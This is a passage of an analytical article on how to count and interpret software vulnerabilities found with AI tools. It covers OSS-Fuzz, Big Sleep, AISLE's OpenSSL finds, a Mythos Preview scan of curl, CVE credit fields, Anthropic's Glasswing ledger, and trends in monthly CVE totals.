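| Denial of service through a text-matching rule | 1 |

All but the last two flaws on the list are memory errors of the kind that sanitizers catch. The maintainers had not yet triaged the last two. The list therefore reflects what the detector can recognize. It doesn't show that language models are best at finding memory errors, or that other flaws are rare.

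Google published a failure count, which few AI bug-hunting announcements include. In a January 2024 experiment covering 297 projects, the model produced harnesses that increased coverage in 160. For the other 137, it produced none that reached new code.

Since then Google has put more of its effort into repair. *From Finding to Fixing*, a July 29, 2026 update by Kilian and Ingram, who work on the service, announced that OSS-Fuzz would pass crashes to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that looks for the cause and writes a patch. The service covers memory errors in C and C++ programs. It checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and breaks no existing tests, and a Google engineer also reviews each patch during the trial phase. The update gives no new count of flaws found with model-written harnesses, so the earlier counts of 26 and then 30 are of little use for judging progress in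 2026.

In *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz*, an agent wrote plausible patches for 61 to 72 percent of past OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities and did about as well on unpatched ones. If such agents sped up repair, the number of vulnerabilities found would become an even weaker indicator of the danger to users.

### Agents that read the code

A newer kind of search works more like a human audit. An agent reads the source code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the program copies data from a file into a buffer without checking the length given in the file against the buffer's size. It then follows the code to see whether an outsider could control that length, and may try to build an input that proves the flaw exists.

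Such an agent can detect errors that never cause a crash. At the FOSDEM conference in February 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, said that AI tools had found more than 100 bugs in his code that compiler checks, code analyzers, fuzzing and audits had all missed. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports his examples. The tools detect comments that disagree with the code below them, departures from a protocol's specification, and wrong assumptions about data from third-party libraries. A fuzzer can detect none of these because it has no information about what the program is supposed to do.

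Google's agent of this kind, Big Sleep, was built by Project Zero, the company's team of vulnerability researchers, and Google DeepMind. Its first find in real software was a stack buffer underflow in SQLite that the team judged exploitable. The team reported it in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day (Google Project Zero, 2024). In August 2025 Google announced another 20 flaws, including some in the video software FFmpeg and the image software ImageMagick. The agent found and reproduced each flaw, and a person then verified it (Çelebi, 2025, *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*). Google at first withheld the details, as is normal, to give maintainers time to fix the flaws (Techzine, *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*), so outsiders could not assess how serious the 20 were when the number made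 the news.

One Big Sleep find came closer to a real attack. In the summer of 2025, Google Cloud announced that the agent and the company's threat intelligence group had identified a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google would not explain how the work was done, so the agent's share of the credit is unclear. If analysts already knew that the attackers had an exploit for SQLite, and perhaps which part of it they were targeting, the agent had far less code to search. The attackers found the flaw before Google did, so a count that recorded it when Google found it would have been a late warning.

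The startup AISLE has the most striking record on a single project. On January 27, 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve vulnerabilities, and AISLE says its AI system originally discovered all of them. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes the company as adding three from the previous autumn and claiming 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs with 2025 numbers. OpenSSL accepted, fixed and published the flaws, so they are real. AISLE's share is impressive because any researcher in the world can examine OpenSSL. But it also depends on how hard others were looking, and with only 14 CVEs in the year, one well-funded newcomer could dominate the list by searching more than anyone else.

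The contribution of AISLE's staff is harder to determine. One of curl's own vulnerability records lists the finder as "Joshua Rogers (Aisle Research)" and doesn't credit an AI system. A forecaster searching the credit fields for AI tools would count this record only if they knew what AISLE does. The flaw could make curl's library return a web address containing login details that were in neither of the original addresses. It doesn't involve a memory error or crash the program.

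Working with Anthropic, Mozilla reported a much larger number, 271 flaws in its Firefox browser found with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's engineers are better judges of these flaws than Anthropic because they know the code best and had to repair whatever they accepted, but they also took part in the search. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes Mozilla's statement that the Firefox team had been working "around the clock" with frontier AI models since February, and that Anthropic had let it use an early version of Mythos Preview. The 271 finds therefore came from a team of specialists working with a strong model. An attacker would have the same source code, but would need other people, or more capable agents, to do what the Firefox team did.

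Anthropic also publicized a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg. Anthropic picked these two from the thousands of zero-days it claimed in April 2026, so they are its best examples and don't show what a typical search finds. The FFmpeg flaw is more informative because Mythos Preview was not simply the first AI system to look at neglected code. Big Sleep had already found flaws in FFmpeg in 2025.

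AI searches can find many flaws in code that outsiders haven't examined before, and companies seldom expose their private code to years of outside scrutiny. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, uses chains of agents to search source code. During an investigation into a company's stolen code repositories, the agents found more than 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. Over ten months the same tool produced tens of thousands of findings, from which Mandiant has so far reported dozens of flaws in popular web extensions and open-source projects that qualified for a CVE number. The ratio isn't an error rate, because many of the findings concerned private code that would never get a CVE number, but it shows that a tool's own total can be much larger than the number that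 reaches the public catalogue.

### A contest with planted flaws

None of these announcements gives the number of flaws the agent missed. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, could count missed flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge because the organizers had planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects. In the August 2025 final, systems built by seven teams had to find and patch the flaws without human help.

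DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. This average includes tasks on which a system found nothing, so it is more useful to a forecaster than the cost of a single successful run.

The proportion doesn't apply to OpenSSL or curl, though. The natural flaws left in those projects have gone unfound through years of searching, whereas the planted flaws were new. The organizers also needed flaws that a test could confirm, which again favors flaws that cause crashes. Seven systems together found the 54 flaws, so an attacker with one system should expect to find fewer.

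Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tests ten combinations of agent software and model on 63 crashes from the final of the contest, which Team Atlanta won. The agents received the code, an input that triggered the crash, and the crash log, and had to write a patch. Because they started with a working input, their scores measure how well they repair vulnerabilities and are only weak evidence of how well they find them.

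### Mythos Preview on curl

The Linux Foundation had arranged access to Mythos Preview for open-source projects, and Stenberg accepted an offer to have the model scan curl. He never received access himself, so someone who had it ran the scan for him. The report, which he received on May 6, 2026, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", where he had expected a long list.

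The curl security team spent several hours on the five reported vulnerabilities and accepted one, which it rated low in severity. Three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false positives among them.

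"Confirmed" had a weak meaning here. According to the report's note on its method, subagents read files in parallel, and the main session then checked each candidate by rereading the source. That can catch a misread line, but it can't settle whether documented behavior counts as a vulnerability, which is a decision about what curl promises its users. In the OSS-Fuzz procedure, by contrast, a crash occurs before anyone claims to have found a vulnerability.

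Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing", at least on the evidence of curl. Other AI tools, mainly AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more CVEs. He saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than those tools had. He also wrote that AI tools had so far found only new instances of familiar kinds of error.

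The comparison is not quite fair to Mythos Preview, partly because, as Stenberg acknowledged, the earlier tools had already found the easy bugs. A reader, William Kiely, suggested in the comments that the person running the scan may have prompted the model only once, while people had used the other tools many times. Neither the effort nor the cost of the scan is public. Stenberg said he had not asked, since the scan was a gift.

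Later releases are stronger evidence against the idea that the scan had left curl with almost no flaws. The following release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium and 14 of low severity. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes them to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. The release after that fixed nine more. Stenberg (2026) then announced that a version due on October 14, 2026 would fix another 22, including one rated high, the third flaw with that rating since 2021.

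| Curl release | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|
| First release after the scan | 18 |
| 8.22.0 | 9 |
| 8.23.0 (due October 14) | 22 |
| Total | 49 |

At most one of the 49 came from the May scan. A few may be in code that the developers wrote afterward, and some of the finders may have used Mythos Preview themselves. The curl project also refused vulnerability reports throughout July, so people may have saved some for August. But the oldest flaw in the first batch dates from March 2001. It involves how curl reuses a connection on which both sides have proved their identity, and the Mythos report had listed connection reuse among the areas covered. If SecurityWeek is right about where the 18 came from, the model examined that area and missed the flaw.

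Stenberg advises continuing to scan with Mythos Preview and other models until they stop finding new problems. More reports arrived from researchers while he was drafting his post about the scan. He expects better tools to find more flaws, and people to find more with existing tools by prompting them differently.

The pattern has a practical use, because the overlap between two searches can indicate how many flaws remain. If two tools search the same code independently, the estimate is

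total flaws ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Suppose one tool finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and three appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 3 = 100, and the tools have found 32 of them. In practice, both tools tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Curl's history can't provide these numbers because the maintainers fix what one tool finds before they run the next. The tools' lists of bugs can therefore hardly overlap, however similar the tools are. Running every tool on the same old version of the code would avoid this problem. Another commenter asked Stenberg whether he could do that with Mythos Preview, and he replied that he would leave such comparisons to others because he mostly cared about improving curl.

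Stenberg was right to worry more about the code than about the ranking of tools, and he also warned against dismissing the tools. He thinks all modern AI models are now good at finding security flaws, and that a project that has never scanned its code with one will probably find a huge number. Curl is close to the hardest target for such a scan. Stenberg says it would be hard to find a project that does more for its security. Most software that attackers target has had far less security work. The model found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl, and the scan report credited safeguards such as strict limits on the size of buffers and numbers with ruling out whole classes of memory error.

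### From a crash to an exploit

A crash proves that an input can reach faulty code. To turn a memory error into an intrusion, an attacker usually has to control what the program writes and where. Modern operating systems also load programs at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker may need a second flaw that reveals those addresses. Nineteen of the 30 flaws on Google's list only allow reading outside a buffer. At best, such flaws reveal useful data, such as an address or a password, and many just crash the program. None of the 30 entries includes a working attack, which OSS-Fuzz doesn't require.

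Other flaws, like the SQL injection described earlier, need much less work after discovery. One of these was in ActiveMQ, an open-source program from the Apache Software Foundation that passes messages between applications. Naveen Sunkavally, a researcher at the security company Horizon3.ai, used Claude to look for flaws in it. He gave the model a couple of basic prompts and a running copy of the program on a network, where it could test its ideas. Claude found a flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-34197, that lets an outsider run commands on the server. Sunkavally, quoted by Garrity, described the result as 80 percent Claude and 20 percent "gift-wrapping by a human". He had also picked the target and built the test setup, but an attacker could have done both just as easily. Attackers have since exploited the flaw, though nobody has shown that they used AI to do so, and CISA has added it to its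 list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

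## CVEs credited to AI tools

Naveen Sunkavally volunteered an estimate of how much of the ActiveMQ discovery was Claude's. CVE records have no field for such an estimate, so most lists of AI-found CVEs depend on someone reading credits, advisories and blog posts and deciding which flaws to include.

### How a credit gets into a record

A CVE record is a structured file that the CNA fills in and publishes. Its format includes an optional list of credits for people, organizations or tools that helped research, discover or repair the flaw. Each credit is free text, and the CNA may attach a role to it. A "finder" identifies the flaw, a "reporter" notifies the vendor or a CNA, an "analyst" validates the flaw, and a "tool" is used in the discovery. Other roles cover coordination, repair and sponsorship.

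An AI system could fit several of these roles. If a consultant uses a language model to find vulnerabilities in a program, checks the results and reports them to the vendor, the format allows the CNA to list the consultant as finder and the model as tool, the model as finder and the consultant as reporter, or the consultant alone. No role is reserved for AI, and the tool role also covers ordinary fuzzers. Searching the credits for product names works better than filtering by role, but it misses products from companies the searcher hasn't heard of, and a search for "Claude" also returns people with that name.

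GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code and assigns CVE numbers for much of it, adopted the same roles in 2023. *Security advisories now have multiple types of credits* (2023) explains that the site automatically labels anyone credited for a private vulnerability report as its reporter. This label doesn't distinguish people who forward a machine's finding from those who find the flaw by studying the code themselves.

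Many credits never reach the CVE record. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, examined all 4,889 records published in a two-week window and found credits in 46.9 percent of them. Crediting practices vary greatly between CNAs.

| CNA | Records | With credits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 570 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0 |
| Linux | 416 | 0 |
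| MITRE | 86 | 0 |
| Red Hat | 143 | 82 |
| Apache | 96 | 60 |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 434 |
| WPScan | 342 | 342 |
| VulDB | 291 | 290 |
| All CNAs | 4,889 | 2,294 |

The four CNAs that recorded no credits published 31 percent of the records. VulnCheck, WPScan and VulDB together supplied nearly half of the records that had credits. A search of the credits field therefore gives very good coverage of WordPress plugins, WPScan's specialty, but misses the Linux kernel entirely.

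GitHub's count is zero because credits in its advisories don't reach the CVE records. The site asks reporters to accept a credit and shows it on the advisory page, but Syed found 238 GitHub-assigned CVE records that credited no one even though their advisories did. GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers in 2026 by August, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), so the gap affects a large part of the catalogue. The National Vulnerability Database's data service also drops credits because its format has no field for them, so anyone counting AI credits in data downloaded from there will find none. Syed traced 43 credited records into the service, and all 43 had lost their credits.

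Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied on the same mailing list that CNAs may leave the field empty (Greg KH, 2026). He wrote that most do, partly because of "the amount of squabbling that ensues" when they try to fill it in. He then took Syed's next message to be from a bot and stopped replying. Syed did the count alone but published the scripts and raw responses so that others can check it.

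Two recent initiatives might make AI's role easier to see. GovExec (2026) describes a pilot in which selected AI companies may assign CVE numbers to flaws found through research with their own models. Every record names the CNA that assigned its number, so these entries would in effect have an AI label. But the CVE Program's document on the pilot also calls for a number for every qualifying public disclosure "regardless of severity level." If AI companies start numbering minor flaws they would once have left out, the count of AI finds will rise even if their models haven't changed. The other initiative is from GCVE, a vulnerability-numbering effort outside the CVE Program, whose *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) defines a way to mark records that AI helped to create, enrich or analyze. A language model can write up a flaw that a person found, so the mark doesn't necessarily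 mean that AI discovered the flaw.

### How the trackers build their lists

The most widely quoted total comes from VulnCheck. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, began a list of CVEs attributed to Anthropic in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program that gives selected partners access to Mythos Preview. While he was compiling it, the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative launched its own collection of AI-assisted discoveries. Garrity merged the two, and VulnCheck reported in July that the combined list contained 1,061 CVEs.

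The report explains the merger but not what evidence qualified a CVE for either list. Its term "AI-assisted" could cover anything from an agent working alone to a researcher asking a chatbot to explain a function. Because one of the two lists covers only Anthropic, the total is more likely to include Anthropic's finds than those of a startup that nobody tracks.

Even so, 1,061 CVEs is a small share of the total. VulnCheck logged 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, or 1.4 percent of the CVEs published in that period, which implies about 35,000 CVEs. If all 1,061 had been published in those six months, they would have made up about 3 percent.

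Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) on September 30. It separates flaws that GTIG considers likely to have been found by AI from the rest. The data cover January 2025 to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). GTIG's classification leaves room for judgment, while VulnCheck's lists rely on attribution, so the two groups of flaws may not match, and a forecaster can't combine them into one series.

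Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) describes GTIG's comparison group as flaws "not attributed to AI." That group must include some flaws that AI found but nobody declared as AI finds.

Headlines about "AI vulnerabilities" may refer to flaws that AI coding tools introduced rather than flaws that AI found. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts these introduced flaws. Its software traces each fix back through the project's version history to the change that caused the flaw, then searches that change for signs of an AI tool, such as a bot's email address or a line naming the tool as co-author. A language model then checks whether the change really caused the flaw. The laboratory calls its numbers a strict lower bound because much AI-written code has no such signs. But it also warns that the results may contain errors, and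 false matches would inflate the count, so it is not strictly a lower bound. A rise in the count means that AI is writing more faulty code or labeling more of what it writes. It doesn't show that AI is finding more flaws, since people using fuzzers may have found all of them.

GTIG also counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software, such as tools for running models or connecting agents. More than 1,500 of them became public in 2026. This software is new and popular, and the count includes its flaws regardless of who wrote the code or who found them.

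### What the humans did

In his account of the ActiveMQ flaw, quoted by Garrity, Sunkavally says he always has Claude take a first pass at source code, and that much of the time it finds something interesting that "doesn't quite rise to the level of a CVE I'd bother reporting". His 80 percent figure is an impression of one successful hunt. It leaves out the hunts that led nowhere and the human judgment needed every time to decide which results deserved a report. An attacker would also need some of that judgment to recognize a flaw worth using, but wouldn't have to write an advisory.

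AISLE claims much more autonomy for its system. The company writes in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) that its staff choose targets and supervise and improve the system, but "don't perform the vulnerability discovery". Staff also review fixes and disclosures by hand for prominent projects, but the company says this rarely changes anything. If this account is accurate, the OpenSSL vulnerabilities were found more autonomously than the ActiveMQ one. The curl record mentioned earlier credits a named AISLE employee and no AI system, but if AISLE worked on curl the way it says it worked on OpenSSL, its system found that vulnerability.

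Infosecurity Magazine reports that Hacktron's AI autonomously discovered CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that lets an outsider run commands without logging in. Calling the discovery autonomous doesn't establish who picked BeyondTrust's products, how many other products the agent searched without success, or who confirmed the result before the vendor heard of it.

CVE-2026-21536 is harder to grade because it is credited to XBOW, the name of both a company and its AI system. The system may have found the flaw while staff set the target and reviewed the report, as they did on HackerOne, but the credit is equally compatible with a staff researcher finding it and using the system for part of the work. The credit is good evidence that the company was involved but much weaker evidence that its agent worked alone.

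Forecasters measuring autonomy should therefore give the most weight to a finder's account of who did what, as long as it includes the failures. A credit that names an AI product is weaker evidence, and a credit that names an AI company is weaker still.

### The Glasswing funnel

In May 2026 Anthropic opened a public ledger for flaws that Claude had found through Project Glasswing. VulnCheck compared the ledger with the CVE catalogue two months later.

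| Stage | Number | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings claimed by Anthropic | 23,019 | 100% |
| Entries in the ledger | 1,611 | 7.0% |
| Published CVEs | 126 | 0.5% |

Garrity wrote that the ledger had never grown beyond the 1,611 entries it opened with, and that more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy without an update. He took the ledger's lack of growth as a sign that claims about AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped." The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) counts the 126 CVEs among the 1,611 entries, which would mean 8 percent of the entries had become CVEs. VulnCheck's wording is less precise and may mean that the CVEs are among the 23,019.

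Only half a percent of the findings are in the catalogue. The other 22,893 are not necessarily all wrong, because a finding can be left out for several other reasons.

A model's finding is unverified until somebody reproduces it, and checking 23,019 findings takes a great deal of skilled work. Some will be duplicates, and others will be false or have no effect on security, like four of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl.

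A finding may be real but still secret while the vendor writes a fix. For a flaw reported when the ledger opened, a 90-day embargo like OSS-Fuzz's would still have been running, or only just ending, when VulnCheck published. The 150 overdue findings are the exception, because Anthropic's own deadline for them had passed.

The vendor may also have more reports than it can handle. Anthropic seems to have foreseen this. It gave the Apache Software Foundation $1.5 million so that maintainers could, in its words, "respond to this changing landscape." Figures from the security company Trail of Bits, whose bug-finding initiative covers 70 open-source codebases, suggest how long the wait for a fix can be. Of 2,036 potential bugs reported, projects had merged fixes for 466, and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. The remaining 1,357 are listed as "reported + confirmed." Because the three groups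 add up to the total, the last apparently includes every report without a fix, even some that were closed as invalid. If so, two-thirds of the reports had not led to a fix, although the initiative was writing patches as well as reporting bugs.

Finally, the vendor may have fixed the flaw without requesting a CVE number, or published a CVE that doesn't mention Anthropic. Garrity counted 126 from the disclosures he had collected. If GitHub or Microsoft published a Glasswing flaw with an empty credits field, he would have had to learn of Anthropic's role from an advisory or a blog post.

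Mozilla's count of 271 Firefox flaws is more than twice the number of CVEs that Garrity could trace to Glasswing (126), so the 126 can't include every real flaw that the model found and a vendor fixed. Either many of the Firefox flaws did not get a separate CVE that credits Anthropic, or the ledger doesn't cover Mozilla's work.

Anthropic's public claims, such as its May figure of more than ten thousand serious bugs, count bugs the model has identified, which is an earlier stage than a published CVE. The two sets of numbers don't contradict each other, but the gap between them is wide enough to allow very different conclusions about the model. Garrity's complaint about the ledger is fair criticism of Anthropic, which had promised disclosure and fallen behind, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview. The ledger gained no entries in two months while partners continued to use the model,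 and it is more likely that nobody was updating the ledger than that the model had stopped finding bugs.

The gap between findings and published CVEs also makes later counts harder to interpret. If 5 percent of the 23,019 findings eventually become CVEs instead of 0.5 percent, they would produce about 1,150 entries, more than VulnCheck's entire list in July, all from searches completed by May. A surge in AI-credited CVEs in early 2027 could therefore consist of old findings delayed by embargoes and backlogs.

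### Are the flaws AI finds more serious?

GTIG's comparison, as Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine report it, seems to answer yes.

| | Likely found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

The risk ratings are GTIG's own and differ from CVSS scores. The last row is calculated by subtraction and gets little attention in the press coverage. If GTIG rated every flaw, about 3 percent of each group was above medium risk. Rounding could hide a difference of a point or so, but the groups differ mainly in their shares of low-risk and medium-risk flaws. AI finds are less often low risk than other finds, and about as likely to be above medium risk.

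The figure for remote code execution is also less significant once severity is considered. Half of the likely AI finds let an outsider run commands, but only 3 percent of the group was rated above medium risk, so at least 47 percent of the flaws allow remote code execution and are rated medium or lower.

GTIG itself warns that the pattern "largely likely reflects how research programs scope and deploy these systems". Researchers send agents to audit infrastructure and the boundaries between ordinary and privileged users. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) adds to these targets core libraries and runtime environments, which other programs need to run. Other CVEs come from all kinds of software, including thousands of small plugins where the typical flaw does less damage.

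This choice of targets could produce the whole gap. Suppose 60 percent of flaws in core infrastructure allow remote code execution, compared with 20 percent of flaws in other software, regardless of who finds them.

| | From core infrastructure | From other software | Allow remote code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Other finds | 15% | 85% | 26% |

In this example, the severe share is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50% for AI finds and 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 20 = 26% for the others. These match GTIG's percentages exactly, even though the example assumes AI has no special ability to find severe flaws. The real proportions are surely different. Separating the effect of ability from the choice of targets would require comparing AI and human finds within the same kind of software or, better, within the same program.

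Publicity could widen the gap further. A company that finds one remote takeover and ten minor leaks will write a blog post about the takeover, so severe flaws are more likely to be credited to AI. Undeclared AI finds in the comparison group narrow the gap if they resemble the declared ones. If a fifth of that group were undeclared AI finds with the same 50 percent rate, the true rate for human finds would be 20 percent, since 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 26.

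As with XBOW's ranking, the human choice of targets is a weaker objection when the question is about attack, because criminals also prefer login gateways and remote-access tools to obscure plugins. GTIG's data suggest that when skilled people direct agents at valuable software, a large share of the flaws the agents find would help someone break in. That holds even if human researchers with the same targets would have done just as well. So far, though, attackers have used such flaws at a low rate.

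### Too many credits or too few

Some entries on the AI lists don't belong there. Security companies sell the tools they credit, and a finder who used a model for a small part of the work can truthfully call the result AI-assisted. But even if AI had contributed almost nothing to half of VulnCheck's 1,061 CVEs, about 530 would remain.

The omissions could easily be larger. Help Net Security reports GTIG's view that public data undercounts AI finds, partly because cloud providers often fix flaws in their running systems without requesting a CVE number. Flaws that vendors find in their own products are another gap, since no outsider is asking for credit. According to The Next Web, Google's staff reported most of the flaws fixed in a recent Chrome update. Garrity suspected that AI tools were behind the jump in Chrome's CVEs that spring but found no firm confirmation of which tools Google had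 used.

Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed a record 622 flaws, and The Next Web reports that the company credited AI discovery for the surge. None of the Microsoft records in Syed's count listed credits. If AI found a fifth of the 622, that update alone fixed about as many flaws found by AI as the Glasswing program had produced in published CVEs.

The count of 1,061 is probably lower than the number of published flaws that AI helped to find, but higher than the number it found without human direction. People chose the targets in both the ActiveMQ and OpenSSL cases, and cases where people did far more than that would still qualify for a list of AI-assisted discoveries.

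Researchers may also credit AI tools less often as using them becomes routine, just as they don't usually credit their debugger or text editor. Sunkavally already uses Claude on every hunt. As more of his colleagues do the same, the number of AI-credited CVEs could level off or fall while the number of flaws found with AI continues to grow.

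## Total CVE counts and the rise of 2026

So many CVE records lack credits that a forecaster may do better to ignore credits and count every entry. Epidemiologists who distrust death certificates do something similar when they estimate how many people would have died in a normal year and count any deaths above that number as excess. A forecaster would extend the CVE trend from before 2026 and look for the point where the actual count departs from it. This method doesn't depend on anyone disclosing their use of AI, but it also picks up anything else that changed the count over the same period.

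In Epoch AI's data, CNAs published an average of 2,052 CVEs a month in the last quarter of 2022 and 4,225 in the last quarter of 2025, so the count roughly doubled in three years. In October 2026 they published 17,004, compared with the about 5,300 they would have published at that pace.

### Epoch AI's monthly table

Epoch AI processes the records in the CVE Program's public repository. It uses the CNA's severity score where one exists and fills the gaps with third-party scores. Its November 21, 2026 copy gives these totals for the year.

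| Month of 2026 | All CVEs | High or critical | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | 2,035 | 48% |
| February | 4,417 | 1,905 | 43% |
| March | 5,923 | 2,926 | 49% |
| April | 5,650 | 2,561 | 45% |
| May | 6,824 | 3,247 | 48% |
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 | 53% |
| July | 9,757 | 5,422 | 56% |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 | 58% |
| September | 14,924 | 7,749 | 52% |
| October | 17,004 | 8,491 | 50% |
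| November (partial) | 12,087 | 5,986 | 50% |

The November row covers only three weeks, so the drop from October is not a real decline.

The number of CVEs rated high or critical roughly quadrupled from January to October, but so did the total number of CVEs. The share rated high or critical rose from 48 percent in January to 58 percent in August, then fell to 50 percent in October. The latest shares may still change, since 9 percent of September's entries had no score yet.

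CVSS scores class far more flaws as severe than GTIG's analysts class as "high risk". Epoch AI's table has 7,045 high or critical CVEs for August. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that GTIG counted 350 high-risk disclosures that month, up from 131 in January and about 3 percent of all disclosures that month. Kelli Vanderlee of GTIG told Greig (2026), in *Google*, that analysts reserve the label for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably, on a wide scale and without major obstacles.

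Epoch AI's best-known chart counts only high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 organizations that it considers notable. These are 17 vendors, such as Microsoft, Apple and Oracle, and four open-source organizations (Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL). Each makes widely used software or hardware and has published at least 50 CVEs since 2020. Epoch AI limits the chart to this group to keep out noisy submissions from less reputable sources. The group's highest monthly total before the Mythos Preview announcement was about 490, and it rose to around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July (Epoch AI, 2026).

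The old record has also changed. An earlier edition by Epoch AI (2026) reported that June's count was more than 3.5 times the record, then about 440. After CNAs revised some of their 2025 scores, the record rose to 490 and the ratio fell to just over three.

Other counts support the size of the rise. Poleg (2026), in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, counted 2,363 severe CVEs from 20 of the same organizations in July, up from 433 a year earlier. He used the vendors' own scores because the National Vulnerability Database rates a roughly constant number of records each month, however many arrive, so its ratings would have hidden much of the increase. For CNAs in general, the security company Rapid7 found that high and critical disclosures had doubled in a year to 8,539 in the second quarter, according to Cyber Daily's *AI-driven disclosures are collapsing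 the window for defenders to patch vulnerabilities* (2026). Epoch AI's table gives 9,933 for that quarter, also about twice the figure a year earlier.

The 21 organizations are a poor sample of the software industry, though. Garrity says at least ten of them took part in Project Glasswing, so companies with early access to Mythos Preview are heavily overrepresented. Between March and July, the count for the 21 organizations rose by at least 2,000, while the count for all CNAs rose by about 2,500. The count for all other CNAs therefore rose by at most about 500, or roughly 20 percent. These figures are approximate because the two series come from different copies of the data. Up to July, most of the increase in severe CVEs came from large organizations, many of which were using new models to search their own products.

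### What a doubling time measures

The monthly CVE total grew by a factor of 2.87 from March to October, a rate of doubling every 4.6 months. Readers could mistake this rate for the speed of AI progress.

The doubling time of the monthly CVE total depends heavily on the starting month. It is 3.8 months if counted from April, when the total was lower than in March, and 6.1 months if counted from December 2025, which was unusually busy. The total also includes flaws that people would have found anyway. Subtracting the late-2025 average of 4,225 from each month leaves an excess that grows from about 1,700 in March to 12,800 in October, doubling every 2.4 months.

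The main problem, whichever starting month is chosen, is that published finds can increase through more searching as well as better detection. The count is a product of several factors, including the amount of searching and the chance of detection, so their growth rates add. Suppose searching doubles every seven months and everything else except detection stays the same. If the count doubles every 4.6 months, the chance of detection doubles only about every 13 months, because 1/4.6 − 1/7 is about 1/13. If searching also doubled every 4.6 months, detection would not have improved.

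An AI system could double its chance of detecting a vulnerability without becoming able to carry out an attack twice as difficult. It might have become better at finding a common kind of error that it used to miss half the time, and still be unable to write an exploit for it.

### The break in October 2022

Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* was online by July 9, 2026, so it could not include the steepest part of the rise. It models the monthly totals since 2017 with a segmented Poisson regression, a standard way to find a change in the growth rate of a count. In its simplest form, with one break, the model is

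log(expected CVEs in month t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

The parameter a sets the starting level, b is the growth rate before the break, T is the month of the break, and c is the change in the growth rate after the break. The last term is zero before T. The analyst tries different versions and picks one using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit but penalizes extra parameters. In the best version, the growth rate increases in October 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT.

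The exact month of the break is uncertain, because a Poisson model expects so little noise that it can mistake ordinary variation for a break. Under such a model, a month with an expected count of 4,225 should usually land within about 130 of it. Real months vary far more. Epoch AI's table has 3,009 CVEs for November 2025 and 5,432 for December. Epoch AI's data, which start in 2020, also show no obvious bend in late 2022. Fourth-quarter counts rose 26 percent in 2021, 20 percent in 2022 and 26 percent in 2023, each compared with the same quarter a year earlier. The break may be visible only against the slower years before 2020. Empirical Security's broader point still holds, because the count was growing quickly well before AI could have been responsible.

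Empirical Security also examined each of the 100 most prolific CNAs and found a recent, measurable acceleration at only 24. Others had been steady or were declining. VulnCheck and VulDB had been accelerating since they began publishing, so their growth was not a response to a sudden flood of AI reports. In a footnote, Empirical Security criticizes analysts who pick a group of CNAs, add up their counts and announce an AI spike. This is a fair warning about any series like Epoch AI's, which covers 21 CNAs.

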